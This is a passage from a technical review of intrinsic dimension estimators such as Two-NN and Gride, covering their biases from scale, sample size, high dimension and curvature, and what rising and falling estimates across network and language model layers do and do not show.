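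In a language model, most of this "noise" is not random, since the same input normally produces the same activations apart from small numerical differences. But incidental details of wording may move activations slightly in many directions. Like noise, these small variations may raise the estimated dimension when the sample is dense but have little effect when it is sparse. Both estimates are valid, but they describe the activations at different scales. Whether the small variations matter for stereotyped processing depends on the behaviour we want to explain.

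Facco and colleagues looked for plateaus in two image collections. The first, the Isomap faces, shows a face in different poses and lighting. They used 598 images, although later papers give 698 for this dataset. Above about 400 images, the estimate was steady at 3.5, slightly more than the accepted value of 3, which counts two directions of pose and one of lighting. The second collection had 1,032 handwritten 2s. The estimate levelled off at 13.4 between about 300 and 500 images, within the range of 12 to 14 given by earlier studies. The full sample gave a higher value, which they attribute to noise.

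The plateau for the handwritten 2s is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers a very small range of scales. In 13.4 dimensions, going from 300 to 500 points brings neighbours only about 4% closer, whereas a tenfold increase in sample size on a plane reduces the distance by more than two-thirds. Agreement with earlier studies supports the figure of 13.4 better than the plateau does. Some datasets show no plateau. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2022) found that the estimated dimension of 6,742 handwritten 1s kept rising, from about 8 to 13, as the neighbourhoods shrank.

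### Gride: changing the scale without discarding points

Thinning, or estimating the dimension from a fraction of the points, increases the scale at the cost of a smaller sample. Gride keeps the whole sample and looks at more distant neighbours instead. In its usual form, it takes the ratio of the distances to neighbours k and 2k, so that

μ = r₂ₖ / rₖ

With k = 1 this is the Two-NN ratio, and doubling k repeatedly gives estimates at larger and larger scales.

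The distribution of this ratio follows from the same picture of random points in a ball. Draw a ball around a point that just reaches neighbour 2k. The 2k − 1 closer neighbours are then scattered uniformly through its volume. Neighbour k is the middle one of these in order of distance, and the ball that reaches it has a fraction μ^(−d) of the outer ball's volume. For k = 1, this fraction is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. As k grows, it becomes concentrated around one half, so each ratio gives more information about d. Denti and colleagues derive the density of the ratio, which for this choice of neighbours is

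f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) · μ^((2k−1)d + 1)]

where B is the beta function, a constant for any given k. Treating the N ratios as independent and adding their log densities gives the log-likelihood:

ln L(d) = N ln d + (k − 1) Σ ln(μᵢ^d − 1) − ((2k − 1)d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ − N ln B(k, k)

With k = 1, the second and last terms vanish, leaving the Two-NN likelihood. For larger k, no formula gives the best value of d directly, but the likelihood has a single peak at d̂, which a computer can find in a fraction of a second. Doimo's 95% interval is d̂ ± 1.96/√I, where I is minus the second derivative of ln L at d̂, so a sharper peak gives a narrower interval.

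Denti and colleagues compared Gride with thinning on the noisy spiral described in the previous section, which has 5,000 points and a true dimension of 1:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-NN, all 5,000 points | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| Two-NN, 1,000 points | 2.99 | 2.81 to 3.18 |
| Two-NN, 50 points | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| Two-NN, 5 points | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| Gride, neighbours 2 and 4 | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
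| Gride, neighbours 100 and 200 | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| Gride, neighbours 250 and 500 | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
| Gride, neighbours 750 and 1,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

Gride eventually recovers the true dimension, while the thinned estimates stay near 3 until only five points are left. The five-point estimate of 1.71 isn't much of a success, because its interval includes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and very small samples push the estimate towards 1 anyway.

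But the comparison somewhat understates how well thinning can work, because each thinned estimate uses one subset and ignores the rest of the data. Facco and colleagues' blocks cover the whole dataset. If 50,000 independent points are split into 50 blocks of 1,000, the average of the 50 estimates has about the same random error as a single estimate from all 50,000 points, but it measures dimension at the scale of a 1,000-point sample. Péter and colleagues developed a related method that averages estimates from many overlapping subsamples. In tests with three other neighbour-based estimators, it usually had lower variance and lower overall error than a single estimate from all the data. They also found that smaller subsamples can add bias because they widen the neighbourhoods.

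Averaging estimates across blocks can't remove the bias in each block's estimate. When Denti and colleagues thinned a noisy two-dimensional cloud of 50,000 points to blocks of 12, the average estimate was biased. Gride, which used every point, did much better at a similar scale.

Gride has another advantage near the noise scale. Distances to the first two neighbours vary a lot from point to point, so even in a thinned sample some points have neighbours close enough for noise to dominate. Distances to the more remote neighbours that Gride uses vary less in relative terms. Doimo tested both methods on a one-dimensional spiral in a plane, with 20,000 points and a little noise, to find the scale at which each began to support a dimension of 1 over 2. Thinning still supported 2 when the average distance between neighbours was about four times the noise level, while Gride already supported 1 at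 about three times.

Doimo also applied both methods to ResNet152, a trained image classifier with about 150 layers, using 90,000 images from 300 classes. The two methods gave similar dimensions overall, and both estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, most steeply in the layers with the highest dimension. The thinned estimates were less stable at the layer where the dimension peaked. So a single estimate for one of these layers depends on the scale, even with a very large sample.

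Gride's intervals need more caution than its estimates. On the spiral, using neighbours 250 and 500 gave an estimate of 1.56 with an interval less than 0.01 wide, which excludes both the true dimension of 1 and the surrounding space's dimension of 3. The formula assumes that the ratios are independent, but when each neighbourhood contains a tenth of the sample, nearby points share most of their neighbours. Large neighbourhoods are also more likely to reach the edge of the cloud or a region of different density. In an example from Doimo, Gride with k = 256 returned 1.930 ± 0.001 for a uniform two-dimensional cloud. Doimo recommends comparing the observed distribution of ratios with the predicted one before trusting the result.

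### What unequal samples do to a comparison

When two conditions have different numbers of points, most of the random error in the comparison comes from the smaller sample. At an ID of 10, comparing 50 points with 5,000 gives a standard error of about 1.4 for the difference, almost the same as for the smaller sample alone, so adding points to the larger condition would barely reduce it.

Unequal sample sizes can also create an apparent difference in dimension where none exists. Ong and colleagues measured how the average of −ln(ln μ) depends on sample size in Gaussian clouds, to correct their estimator for it. Their fitted values imply that the uncorrected estimator would give about 8.5 for 100 points from a ten-dimensional cloud, and about 9.2 for 1,000 points. Two-NN combines the same ratios differently, so its estimates would not be identical. A gap of 0.7 is smaller than the random error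 in a single comparison between samples of these sizes, but it would tend to recur in the same direction at every layer and in every repetition, so it could look like a robust finding.

The smaller sample usually gives the lower estimate, both because of this bias and because it picks up less noise. A researcher who reads low ID as a sign of stereotyped processing would therefore tend to find it in whichever condition has less data. Sample sizes can also become unequal during the analysis. If the software deletes duplicate activations, the more repetitive condition loses more points, and that alone may lower its estimate.

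We can't correct for this with a fixed rule, because small samples sometimes bias the estimate upward instead. On the Isomap faces, Doimo found that the estimate rose from 3.5 to about 4 as the neighbourhoods grew, so a smaller sample of faces would tend to give a higher estimate. Curvature can cause this when neighbours are far enough apart to lie on different parts of a folded surface.

A simple way to compare samples of different sizes is to subsample the larger one repeatedly to the size of the smaller one and average the estimates. Another is to use Gride with k proportional to the sample size. For example, neighbours 10 and 20 among 5,000 points are at about the same scale as neighbours 1 and 2 among 500. Doimo compares samples of different sizes using N/k̄, the sample size divided by the average rank of the neighbours. On the handwritten 1s, four estimators applied to different numbers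 of images gave similar dimensions when N/k̄ was about the same.

Both remedies match the fraction of each cloud that a neighbourhood covers, but not the neighbourhood's absolute size. Suppose that in one condition activations vary less along their main directions, as we would expect if processing were more stereotyped, while the small, noise-like variations stay the same. Neighbours are then closer together, so the small variations account for more of the distance between them, and the estimated ID can rise even though both samples have the same number of points.

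## What happens when the true dimension is high?

Two-NN assumes that the cloud is approximately flat and evenly filled out to each point's second neighbour. In high dimensions, this assumption fails at any realistic sample size. Neighbour distances shrink in proportion to N^(−1/d), and with 1,000 points this factor is 0.25 in five dimensions but 0.87 in fifty. Reducing it to 0.25 in fifty dimensions would take 4^50 points, or about 10^30. If 1,000 points lie at random on a fifty-dimensional sphere, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about three-quarters as far away as an average point. Because even the nearest neighbours are far away, the estimate depends on the shape of the whole cloud. On most of the high-dimensional shapes researchers have tested, it is too low.

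### Why the estimate falls short

As the dimension rises, the neighbour ratios get closer to 1, with a median of only 1.007 in a hundred dimensions. This magnifies the effect of small distortions, though it causes no bias by itself. Adding 0.001 to the median ratio lowers the implied dimension from 100 to about 87, while the same change in two dimensions has almost no effect.

Distance concentration causes such a distortion. In high dimensions, the distances between random points become nearly equal. On a sphere, this happens because almost every pair of points is close to 90° apart as seen from the centre. The distances vary by about 15% around their average in ten dimensions and by 1.6% in a thousand.

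The sphere also shows how concentration lowers the estimate. Draw a patch around one point that extends to an angle θ, and let P be the fraction of the sphere inside it. When d is large, ln P grows with θ at a rate of about d · cos θ / sin θ. Two-NN uses the straight-line distance r = 2 sin(θ/2), so we need the growth of ln P relative to ln r, which is about

2d · cos θ / (1 + cos θ)

The growth rate equals d for a tiny patch but falls to two-thirds of d at 60°, because less of the sphere is left for the patch to grow into. Two-NN measures the growth rate at the angle of the nearest neighbours, which widens as the dimension rises.

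This formula agrees well with simulations by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. They applied Two-NN to 100 samples of 500 points from spheres and from solid balls:

| True dimension | Typical angle to nearest neighbour on the sphere | Formula for the sphere | Mean estimate, sphere | Mean estimate, ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
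| 5 | 21° | 4.8 | 4.90 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 38° | 8.8 | 9.17 | 8.79 |
| 20 | 52° | 15.2 | 15.90 | 15.53 |

With 5,000 points, the formula gives about 33 for a 50-dimensional sphere, 53 for a 100-dimensional one and 210 for a 1,000-dimensional one. At very high dimensions, the estimate grows only with the square root of the true dimension, so doubling the true dimension raises the estimate by about 40%.

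Schulte and Rügamer found the same pattern in balls. For each dimension, they drew 5,000 points uniformly from a ball, repeated this 20 times, and compared the average estimates with the true dimension. Both Two-NN and the Levina-Bickel estimator underestimated it, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours in the Levina-Bickel estimator did not remove the bias.

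They argue that these high dimensions matter in practice because the embeddings of recent image models have thousands of coordinates, but their own results suggest that this ambient dimension has little effect. When they fixed the true dimension at 50 and varied the number of coordinates, the estimates hardly changed. Similarly, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux placed a five-dimensional sphere in spaces of 6 to 50 dimensions, and the estimates from all eight of their estimators stayed the same. The bias of Two-NN therefore depends on the unknown intrinsic dimension, and a language model's 4,096 coordinates don't cause it by themselves.

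For a spherical cloud of 10,000 points, an estimate of 10 would correspond to a true dimension between 10 and 11, but an estimate of 40 would correspond to a true dimension of roughly 60. High-dimensional bias therefore matters much more for last-token clouds with estimates near 40 than for clouds with estimates near 10.

### Edges and uneven density

Researchers often attribute the underestimation to edge effects. In a ball, the fraction of the volume within 90% of the radius is 0.9^d, which is 59% in five dimensions, 12% in twenty and 0.5% in fifty. Almost every point in a high-dimensional ball is therefore near the surface, with no neighbours beyond it. Binnie and colleagues attribute underestimation mainly to this effect and to small samples.

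The table suggests that Two-NN's underestimation does not depend on edges. A sphere has no edge, yet Two-NN underestimates the dimension of a 20-dimensional sphere by 4.1, compared with 4.5 for a 20-dimensional ball. Points also don't crowd towards the edge of every high-dimensional shape. Binnie and colleagues give the example of a sphere stretched into a tube of fixed length, where the share of points near the two ends is the same in every dimension.

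Facco and colleagues, in contrast, reported overestimates for Gaussian clouds and for cubes with sharp edges. The Gaussian overestimate may come from points in the tail of the cloud. A ball growing around such a point reaches into denser regions, so it gains points faster than r^d and the local dimension looks too high. Near the centre the effect is reversed, but the net effect can still be an overestimate at moderate dimensions, before concentration dominates.

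Results for the Levina-Bickel estimator fit this account. Binnie and colleagues applied it with the same settings to 5,000 points from a 20-dimensional Gaussian and from a flat 20-dimensional cloud. It gave 17.2 for the Gaussian and 15.7 for the flat cloud. Both estimates are too low, but the Gaussian one is closer to 20.

The overestimate for cubes is harder to explain, because missing neighbours near an edge should lower the estimate. A short argument confirms this for evenly filled cubes. For any point in the cube, we can draw the ball that just reaches its second neighbour. If we shrink the part of the cube inside this ball to half its size, towards the point, the copy still lies inside the cube. A ball of half the radius therefore contains at least (1/2)^d of that part's volume, and usually more near an edge. The same argument works for any other fraction of the radius, so large neighbour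 ratios are at least as common as the Pareto formula predicts, and large ratios lower the estimate. An overestimate would have to come from something else, such as sampling error or the details of the fit.

Much of the apparent conflict between Facco and colleagues and the later surveys comes from differences in what they tested. Facco and colleagues accurately estimated the dimension of a 14-dimensional cube, but that cube had no edges, and their convergence tests stopped at ten dimensions. The later surveys used curved or bounded shapes, higher dimensions and often far fewer points.

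Uneven sampling makes the problem worse. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew points from skewed distributions instead of uniform ones, all eight estimators became more biased in general, and the underestimation on high-dimensional spheres and balls became much more severe. However, the bias fell on a group of strongly curved shapes. They suggest this happened because the points crowded into a few regions and missed the parts with the most difficult curvature.

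### Curvature can push the estimate up

Greater curvature does not always increase error. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux varied the radius of a five-dimensional sphere from 0.01 to 100 and found almost no change in any estimator's results. Shrinking a sphere increases its curvature but also brings the points closer together, so each neighbourhood still covers the same share of the surface.

Curvature that varies from place to place harms the estimates more. They tested a deformed three-dimensional sphere that winds through six dimensions, and the estimators did worse as its folds became more complex. Among the methods that treat neighbourhoods as flat, they judged Two-NN the most robust to curvature, probably because it uses small neighbourhoods. Noise weakens this advantage. When they added noise to two spheres of different sizes, the estimates worsened faster on the smaller, more curved one.

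The direction of the error also depends on the shape. Binnie and colleagues compared the six-dimensional sphere with SO(4), the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, which also has six dimensions and no edge. With 2,500 points and large neighbourhoods, the Levina-Bickel estimate was too low on the sphere and too high on SO(4). Overestimation was common on rotation groups in general, probably because bending a surface through extra dimensions shortens the straight-line distance between its far-apart parts, so a growing ball gains points too quickly. On a sphere, the shrinking supply of new surface outweighs this effect.

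### How Two-NN ranks in the benchmarks

The two surveys assess Two-NN similarly. Binnie and colleagues tested 13 estimators on 24 artificial datasets with dimensions from 1 to 70, using 625 to 5,000 points and 20 samples of each. They credit Two-NN with working well on small samples and needing little tuning, but not with low variance, accuracy above six dimensions or good performance on nonlinear shapes. They credit only two estimators with performing well in high dimensions: DANCo, which uses angles as well as distances, and ESS, which uses the shapes of simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents) formed by neighbouring points. No estimator was satisfactory on nonlinear datasets above six dimensions.

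Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 18 manifolds with dimensions from 1 to 20, using 500 and 2,000 points. With 500 evenly distributed, noise-free points, Two-NN was the best overall in low dimensions. With 2,000, it was nearly unbiased on the manifolds where it already did well, but it still performed poorly in high dimensions. They name the two best estimators overall as Two-NN and CA-PCA, a version of local principal component analysis that adjusts for curvature.

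Tuning affects how far these rankings can be trusted. Local principal component analysis needs a rule for which variances are large enough to count, and Binnie and colleagues could choose its settings knowing the true dimension. On a curved six-dimensional dataset with 5,000 points, the best settings for that dataset gave exactly 6, but the settings that worked best across the whole benchmark gave 11. A researcher with real activations can't tune a method this way, because the true dimension is unknown. Two-NN has almost nothing to tune apart from trimming, so its benchmark scores are a fairer guide to how it will perform on new data.

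Real data changed the rankings considerably. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux applied their estimators to three standard datasets without known true dimensions, and compared the results with commonly accepted values:

| Dataset | Accepted dimension | Two-NN | CA-PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 698 images of a face | 3 | 3.49 | 25.71 |
| 6,742 handwritten 1s | 8 to 11 | 12.98 | 84.66 |
| 6,240 recordings of spoken letters | 16 to 22 | 9.11 | 54.22 |

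CA-PCA had been almost perfect on evenly sampled artificial data with 2,000 points. The researchers suggest that it failed here because these datasets have many coordinates, whose small variances can add up. Two-NN was much closer, but it was too high on the handwritten digits and gave the lowest estimate of the eight methods on the spoken letters. The other neighbour-based methods gave 12.6 to 14.3 for the letters, so high dimension alone is unlikely to explain why Two-NN's estimate was as low as 9.

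### Why a lower bound is not enough

Many papers acknowledge the bias by calling the estimate a lower bound on the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer object that lower bounds can be compared only if the bias is consistent, and their separate theorem about a network's layers casts doubt on this. The benchmarks show two further problems, even for point clouds from the same layer.

Noise and some kinds of curvature can raise the estimate above the true dimension, so it is not always a lower bound. In Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's tests on noisy data, Two-NN's bias on high-dimensional manifolds changed from negative to positive as the sample grew. At some sample size in between, the two errors would cancel and the estimate would look accurate by accident.

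Even when the estimates are lower bounds on the true dimension, the condition with the higher estimate may not have the higher dimension. For example, two conditions with estimates of 15 and 20 could have true dimensions of 40 and 25. To rank the conditions by dimension, we need to know how the bias behaves in each.

If the two clouds have the same shape and sample size and differ only in dimension, the bias mostly makes the difference look smaller. Spheres of dimension 10 and 20 differ by a factor of 2, but their estimates of 9.17 and 15.90 differ by a factor of 1.73. On spheres of very high dimension, a true difference of 10% shrinks to about 5%, and detecting it takes about four times as many points. The cloud with the higher dimension still gets the higher estimate, so a researcher who found a clear difference between such clouds could trust its direction but would probably be understating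 its size.

If the shapes differ, the bias can create a difference, hide one or reverse it. The results that Binnie and colleagues give for the Levina-Bickel estimator, with 5,000 points and the same settings throughout, include examples of all three:

| Comparison | True dimensions | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian and flat cloud | 20 and 20 | 17.2 and 15.7 |
| Curved manifold and cube | 12 and 17 | 14.2 and 14.3 |
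| Unevenly sampled manifold and paraboloid | 10 and 9 | 6.6 and 7.2 |

Two-NN uses closer neighbours, so it would give somewhat different numbers, but it relies on the same growth of probability with distance. The standard deviations across samples were at most 0.13, so averaging over more samples of the same size would not have helped.

This matters for claims about stereotyped processing because two conditions could easily produce clouds of different shapes. Suppose that in one condition most activations crowd around a few typical values, while a minority are spread widely. Both conditions might have the same number of independent directions, but the uneven density could lower the estimate for the first. The crowding might itself be a form of stereotyped processing, but it would be a change in how often the model uses different parts of its range, and it would be a mistake to report it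 as a loss of dimensions.

### Do corrections help?

Several methods try to correct the bias by calibration. DANCo measures the distances and angles between neighbours. It then picks the dimension in which points simulated from a simple shape, such as a ball, match those measurements most closely. This works very well when the data resemble the simulations. With 500 points, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux got a mean estimate of 20.13 for the 20-dimensional sphere and 20.01 for the ball. Binnie and colleagues got 71 for a 70-dimensional cube, where the Levina-Bickel estimator gave 40.

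On other shapes, the correction can fail or even make the estimate worse. For the 12-dimensional curved manifold in the table above, DANCo gave 16.9, further from the truth than the uncorrected 14.2. For the unevenly sampled ten-dimensional manifold, it gave only 7.3. On the three real datasets, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that applying DANCo directly often gave values close to the number of coordinates. Earlier studies had obtained sensible values by adapting the method, for example by capping the candidate dimensions. Binnie and colleagues warn that any such correction relies on the data resembling the calibration set and on the uncorrected estimates usually being too low, neither of which holds for rotation groups.

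Another method, IDEA, extrapolates instead. It estimates the dimension from subsamples of different sizes, fits a curve that levels off, and uses the value at which it levels off as the estimate for an infinite sample. This avoids choosing a reference shape, but the curve has to be accurate far beyond the sample sizes used to fit it. In fifty dimensions, a tenfold increase in sample size brings neighbours less than 5% closer, so the subsamples provide very little information about short distances.

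L2N2, a 2026 estimator from Ong and colleagues, puts Two-NN's neighbour ratios into a different formula. They prove that it converges as the sample grows, but in high dimensions no one can collect enough points to approach that limit. In their tests with 2,500 points, the new formula cut Two-NN's average error by only about a tenth, much less than L2N2's own error fell when neighbours were closer.

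L2N2 also has a correction for sample size, which Ong and colleagues fitted to Gaussian clouds. Gaussian clouds can give higher estimates than other clouds of the same dimension, so the correction may be too small for those other clouds. If it multiplies the estimates for two conditions by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same, including any part of it that comes from a difference in the clouds' shape.

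## Do the estimates track the true dimension of a network's activations?

In many networks, the estimated ID rises over the early layers and falls over the later ones. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the rise must reflect something other than the true dimension, which can't increase from one layer to the next. Researchers nevertheless often take this pattern to mean that a network first expands its representation of the inputs and then compresses it.

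### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found the pattern in image classifiers, in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They applied Two-NN to 14 trained networks, using 500 images from each of seven categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the two largest families of networks, VGG and ResNet, the average ID rose to between 100 and 120 about a fifth to two-fifths of the way through the network, then fell. The ID of the last hidden layer, measured on about 2,000 images from all categories, ranged from about 12 to 25 across the networks.

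The shape appeared only after training. One VGG network had a flat profile when its weights were random, which the researchers attribute to random layers roughly preserving the shape of the cloud. When they trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the ID grew in the second half of the network instead of falling. Among the properly trained networks, those with a lower ID in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer errors on new images (the correlation between ID and error was 0.94). These results made ID attractive as a summary of what a network has learned.

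The heights of the peaks are much less certain than the shape. Ansuini and colleagues treat values above about 20 as lower bounds. If the clouds were spherical, an estimate of 110 from 500 images would correspond to a true dimension of nearly 500.

Language models show a similar profile at lower values. Using last-token clouds and Gride, Cheng and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers of all five models they tested. In four, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak was absent in untrained models and grew during Pythia's training. Around the peak, the activations also began to support tests of syntax and meaning, so Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as a phase in which the model forms an abstract representation of the text.

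Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at the final token in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. They measured the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results, and the output of each layer's MLP before the model adds it to that total. The MLP is the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Across layers, the estimates for the MLP outputs clearly rose and then fell, while those for the residual stream changed more smoothly. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, while the activations had 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

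They also converted each layer's residual stream directly into an answer, to see at which layer the model's answer was settled. On a set of science and mathematics questions, the sharpest jump in accuracy always came after the ID peak. They describe this relationship as correlational, and it varies by task. In larger Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy began to rise just after the ID reached a low point. The link between final-layer ID and accuracy was also much weaker than in image classifiers, and it disappeared when they excluded models that did no better than the baseline.

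*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports Two-NN peaks of 19.2 to 22.1 in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Each estimate used about 1,800 activations, taken at every token position in passages from Wikipedia. The peaks were close together even though the number of coordinates per activation ranged from 768 to 2,048. Mabrok takes the rise and fall of the estimates as evidence that the activations lie on a smooth manifold whose dimension changes from layer to layer.

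### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer object that a network's layers can't increase the dimension of the data passing through them. Their argument depends on a property of functions called the Lipschitz condition. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

A Lipschitz function never stretches a distance by more than a fixed factor L. Schulte and Rügamer list common network components that satisfy this condition, including linear and convolutional layers, standard activation functions, pooling, normalisation and residual additions. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz.

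Now take a small ball of radius ρ around an activation x in one layer. Every point in it lands within Lρ of f(x) in the next layer. If P is the probability distribution of the activations in the first layer and Q is the distribution in the next, the larger ball must hold at least as much probability:

Q(B(f(x), Lρ)) ≥ P(B(x, ρ))

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lρ), which is negative when ρ is small enough, reverses the inequality:

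log Q(B(f(x), Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log P(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L)

As ρ shrinks to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity while log L stays fixed, so log L becomes negligible. The left side then approaches the pointwise dimension in the new layer and the right side approaches the pointwise dimension in the old one, so the dimension can't be higher in the new layer than in the old.

The Lipschitz condition is essential here because a continuous map without it can raise dimension. Peano's curve, for example, maps a line continuously onto a square by stretching short distances by arbitrarily large factors.

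The argument mostly holds even for two kinds of component that aren't Lipschitz over all possible inputs. Standard self-attention, which lets a language model combine information from different tokens, is one of them, but Schulte and Rügamer note that it is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. Some models also contain sudden switches, such as a router that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. These break the Lipschitz condition at the switching points, but if the function is Lipschitz on each side of every switch, the argument still works for each piece separately.

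The argument also holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, such as one for each image class. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the ID of each class separately in a ResNet, and the estimates still rose over the early layers.

They conclude that the estimates don't follow the true dimension even in relative terms. If Two-NN were biased but still ranked point clouds correctly by dimension, its estimates could never rise from one layer to the next. They propose correct ranking as a minimum test for future estimators.

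### Which clouds the theorem covers

The theorem applies to two clouds when the network computes each point in the second from the corresponding point in the first. Ansuini and colleagues recorded whole layers of image classifiers, so their clouds meet this condition. Last-token clouds don't, because a language model computes the final token's new activation from the previous activations of all the tokens. The final token can therefore gain information that its own previous activation did not contain.

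For example, suppose that every prompt has the same length and ends with a full stop. Before the first layer, the activations at the full stop are identical, so the cloud is a single point of dimension zero. After one layer of attention they differ, because each now depends on the words before the full stop. Similarly, some vision transformers add a special token to collect information about the image, and this token starts as the same vector for every image. Its cloud must gain dimensions in the early layers to carry any information about the image.

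The rising estimates in last-token clouds don't necessarily contradict Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, although their paper treats them as another contradiction. The theorem only limits a last-token cloud to the dimension of all the tokens' activations taken together, which could be far higher than that of the final token's previous activation. For the same reason, a rise in the estimates for Mabrok's clouds of individual tokens needn't contradict the theorem. Neither need a rise across the MLP outputs in which Joshi and colleagues found their clearest humps, since a model doesn't compute one MLP's output from the previous MLP's output alone.

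Schulte and Rügamer's other result, that the true dimension of a language model's activations is exactly zero, applies to every layer. There are only countably many prompts, so any activation the model produces has some positive probability c. A ball of radius r around that activation has probability at least c however small r is, and log c / log r goes to zero as r shrinks. On this definition, the true dimension does not change from layer to layer.

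They don't extend this argument to images. A digital image also has a finite number of possible values, but they regard this as a technical approximation to continuously varying light, whereas words are discrete by nature. This distinction is reasonable, but in both cases the strict limit applies only at a scale that no experiment reaches. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so a sample of 10,000 prompts is far too sparse to reveal that the set of possible activations is discrete.

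At the embedding layer, before any processing, the final token's activation depends only on which token it is and perhaps its position, so prompts that end in the same word can have identical activations. Estimates at this layer are therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much the ID rises.

### What changes when the estimate rises

To find out what drives the profile, Schulte and Rügamer measured the distances from each point to its neighbours, using 10,000 prompts and three language models. These distances grew across the layers. In the early layers, the distances to the nearest neighbours grew by similar amounts to the distances to the 32nd and 64th. They argue that this pushes the neighbour ratios towards 1, which raises the estimate. In later layers, the distances to the farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimate fell a little.

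This explanation works only if "similar amounts" means adding a similar amount to each distance, not multiplying each by a similar factor. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 10 and 11, a ratio of 1.1. If every distance triples, they become 30 and 33, the ratio stays at 1.1, and the Two-NN estimate doesn't change. If every distance instead grows by 20, they become 30 and 31, and the ratio falls to 1.033. Two clouds with median ratios of 1.1 and 1.033 would have estimated dimensions of about 7 and 21.

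Schulte and Rügamer also found that the activations moved further from the origin at the same time, and suggest that this expansion increases neighbour distances. But uniform expansion can't change the ID estimate. In their convolutional image networks, the activations also tended to move closer to the origin with depth, even though the ID rose in the early layers. The cloud of activations must therefore change shape as well as size. In a language model, this could happen if each layer adds prompt-specific information in many new directions. That would separate every pair of activations by roughly the same extra amount, bringing the ratios of neighbour distances closer to 1.

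They ruled out the number of coordinates and the average angle between activations from different prompts as alternative explanations for the profile in these language models. The number of coordinates is 4,096 at every layer, and the average angle changed little from layer to layer.

The best match came from an entropy measure of how widely variance is spread. After centring the activations, they divided each principal component's variance by the total to get shares pᵢ, and computed

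S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If D components have equal variance and the rest have none, the entropy S is ln D, so e^S is a soft count of directions, much like the participation ratio. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, e^S is 2.4 and the participation ratio is 2. Scaling the whole cloud doesn't change each component's share of the variance, so entropy, like the Two-NN estimate but unlike the size of the activations, doesn't depend on scale. Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy rose and fell across the layers much as the estimated ID did in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. They suggest reading the ID profile as a sign of how variance is spread over linear directions.

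A calculation by Hadfield shows why the Two-NN estimate and the participation ratio might be related. In a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance between two random points is a sum of squared normal variables, each weighted by the variance in one direction. A standard approximation replaces this sum with a scaled chi-squared variable that has the same mean and variance. Its degrees of freedom equal the cloud's participation ratio. (Hadfield's own measure of dimension has the same form but uses standard deviations instead of variances.) The chance that two points lie within a small distance r of each other then grows roughly as r to the power of the participation ratio, so Two-NN should return about that number.

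The approximation describes typical distances better than very short ones, and Two-NN uses the shortest distances in the sample. With enough points, Two-NN will count every direction with any variance. In Hadfield's example of 1,000 points in a plane, the spread-based measure gave 1.51, while Two-NN gave 1.94, close to the true value of 2. We should therefore expect the two measures to agree best in sparse, high-dimensional clouds, where even the nearest neighbours are far apart.

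The spread of variance can't be the whole explanation, though. Ansuini and colleagues generated a Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations as the last hidden layer of a VGG network. Two-NN gave an estimate of about 18 for the real activations and a far higher one for the artificial cloud, which kept growing with the sample size. The real activations evidently lay on a curved surface that could not be detected from the variances alone. Ansuini and colleagues also counted the principal components needed to reach 90% of the variance at each layer. The profile of this count across layers was much the same before and after training, while the Two-NN profile went from flat to humped. These direct comparisons are stronger evidence than a resemblance between two smooth curves across a few dozen layers.

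### Reading the estimate at a finite scale

Defenders of ID estimates can accept the theorem and still find the profile informative. Ansuini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the ID of real data always depends on the scale of the distances, and Cheng and colleagues chose the number of neighbours for each model by looking for a plateau. On this view, the estimate measures how many directions the activations vary in appreciably, compared with the distances between neighbours, and a Lipschitz function can increase that number.

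If 1,000 points lie on a strip of paper one metre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide, neighbours are about a millimetre apart. At that scale the strip looks like a line, so Two-NN returns about 1, although the true dimension is 2. If a layer stretches the strip sideways into a square, the estimate rises to 2 while the true dimension stays the same. The estimate also rises to 2 if the layer instead shrinks the length to a tenth of a millimetre and leaves the width alone, so the estimate can rise even when no distance grows.

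The inequality in the proof allows for this, because the effect of log L vanishes only in the limit. Take a ten-dimensional cloud of 10,000 points, in units where a ball of radius ρ has probability ρ¹⁰. A typical nearest neighbour is about 0.4 away. If the next layer can stretch distances by up to a factor of 2, the right side of the inequality at that radius is about 40, not 10. Lowering it to 11 would take about 10³³ points. The theorem therefore allows large increases at the scales researchers can measure.

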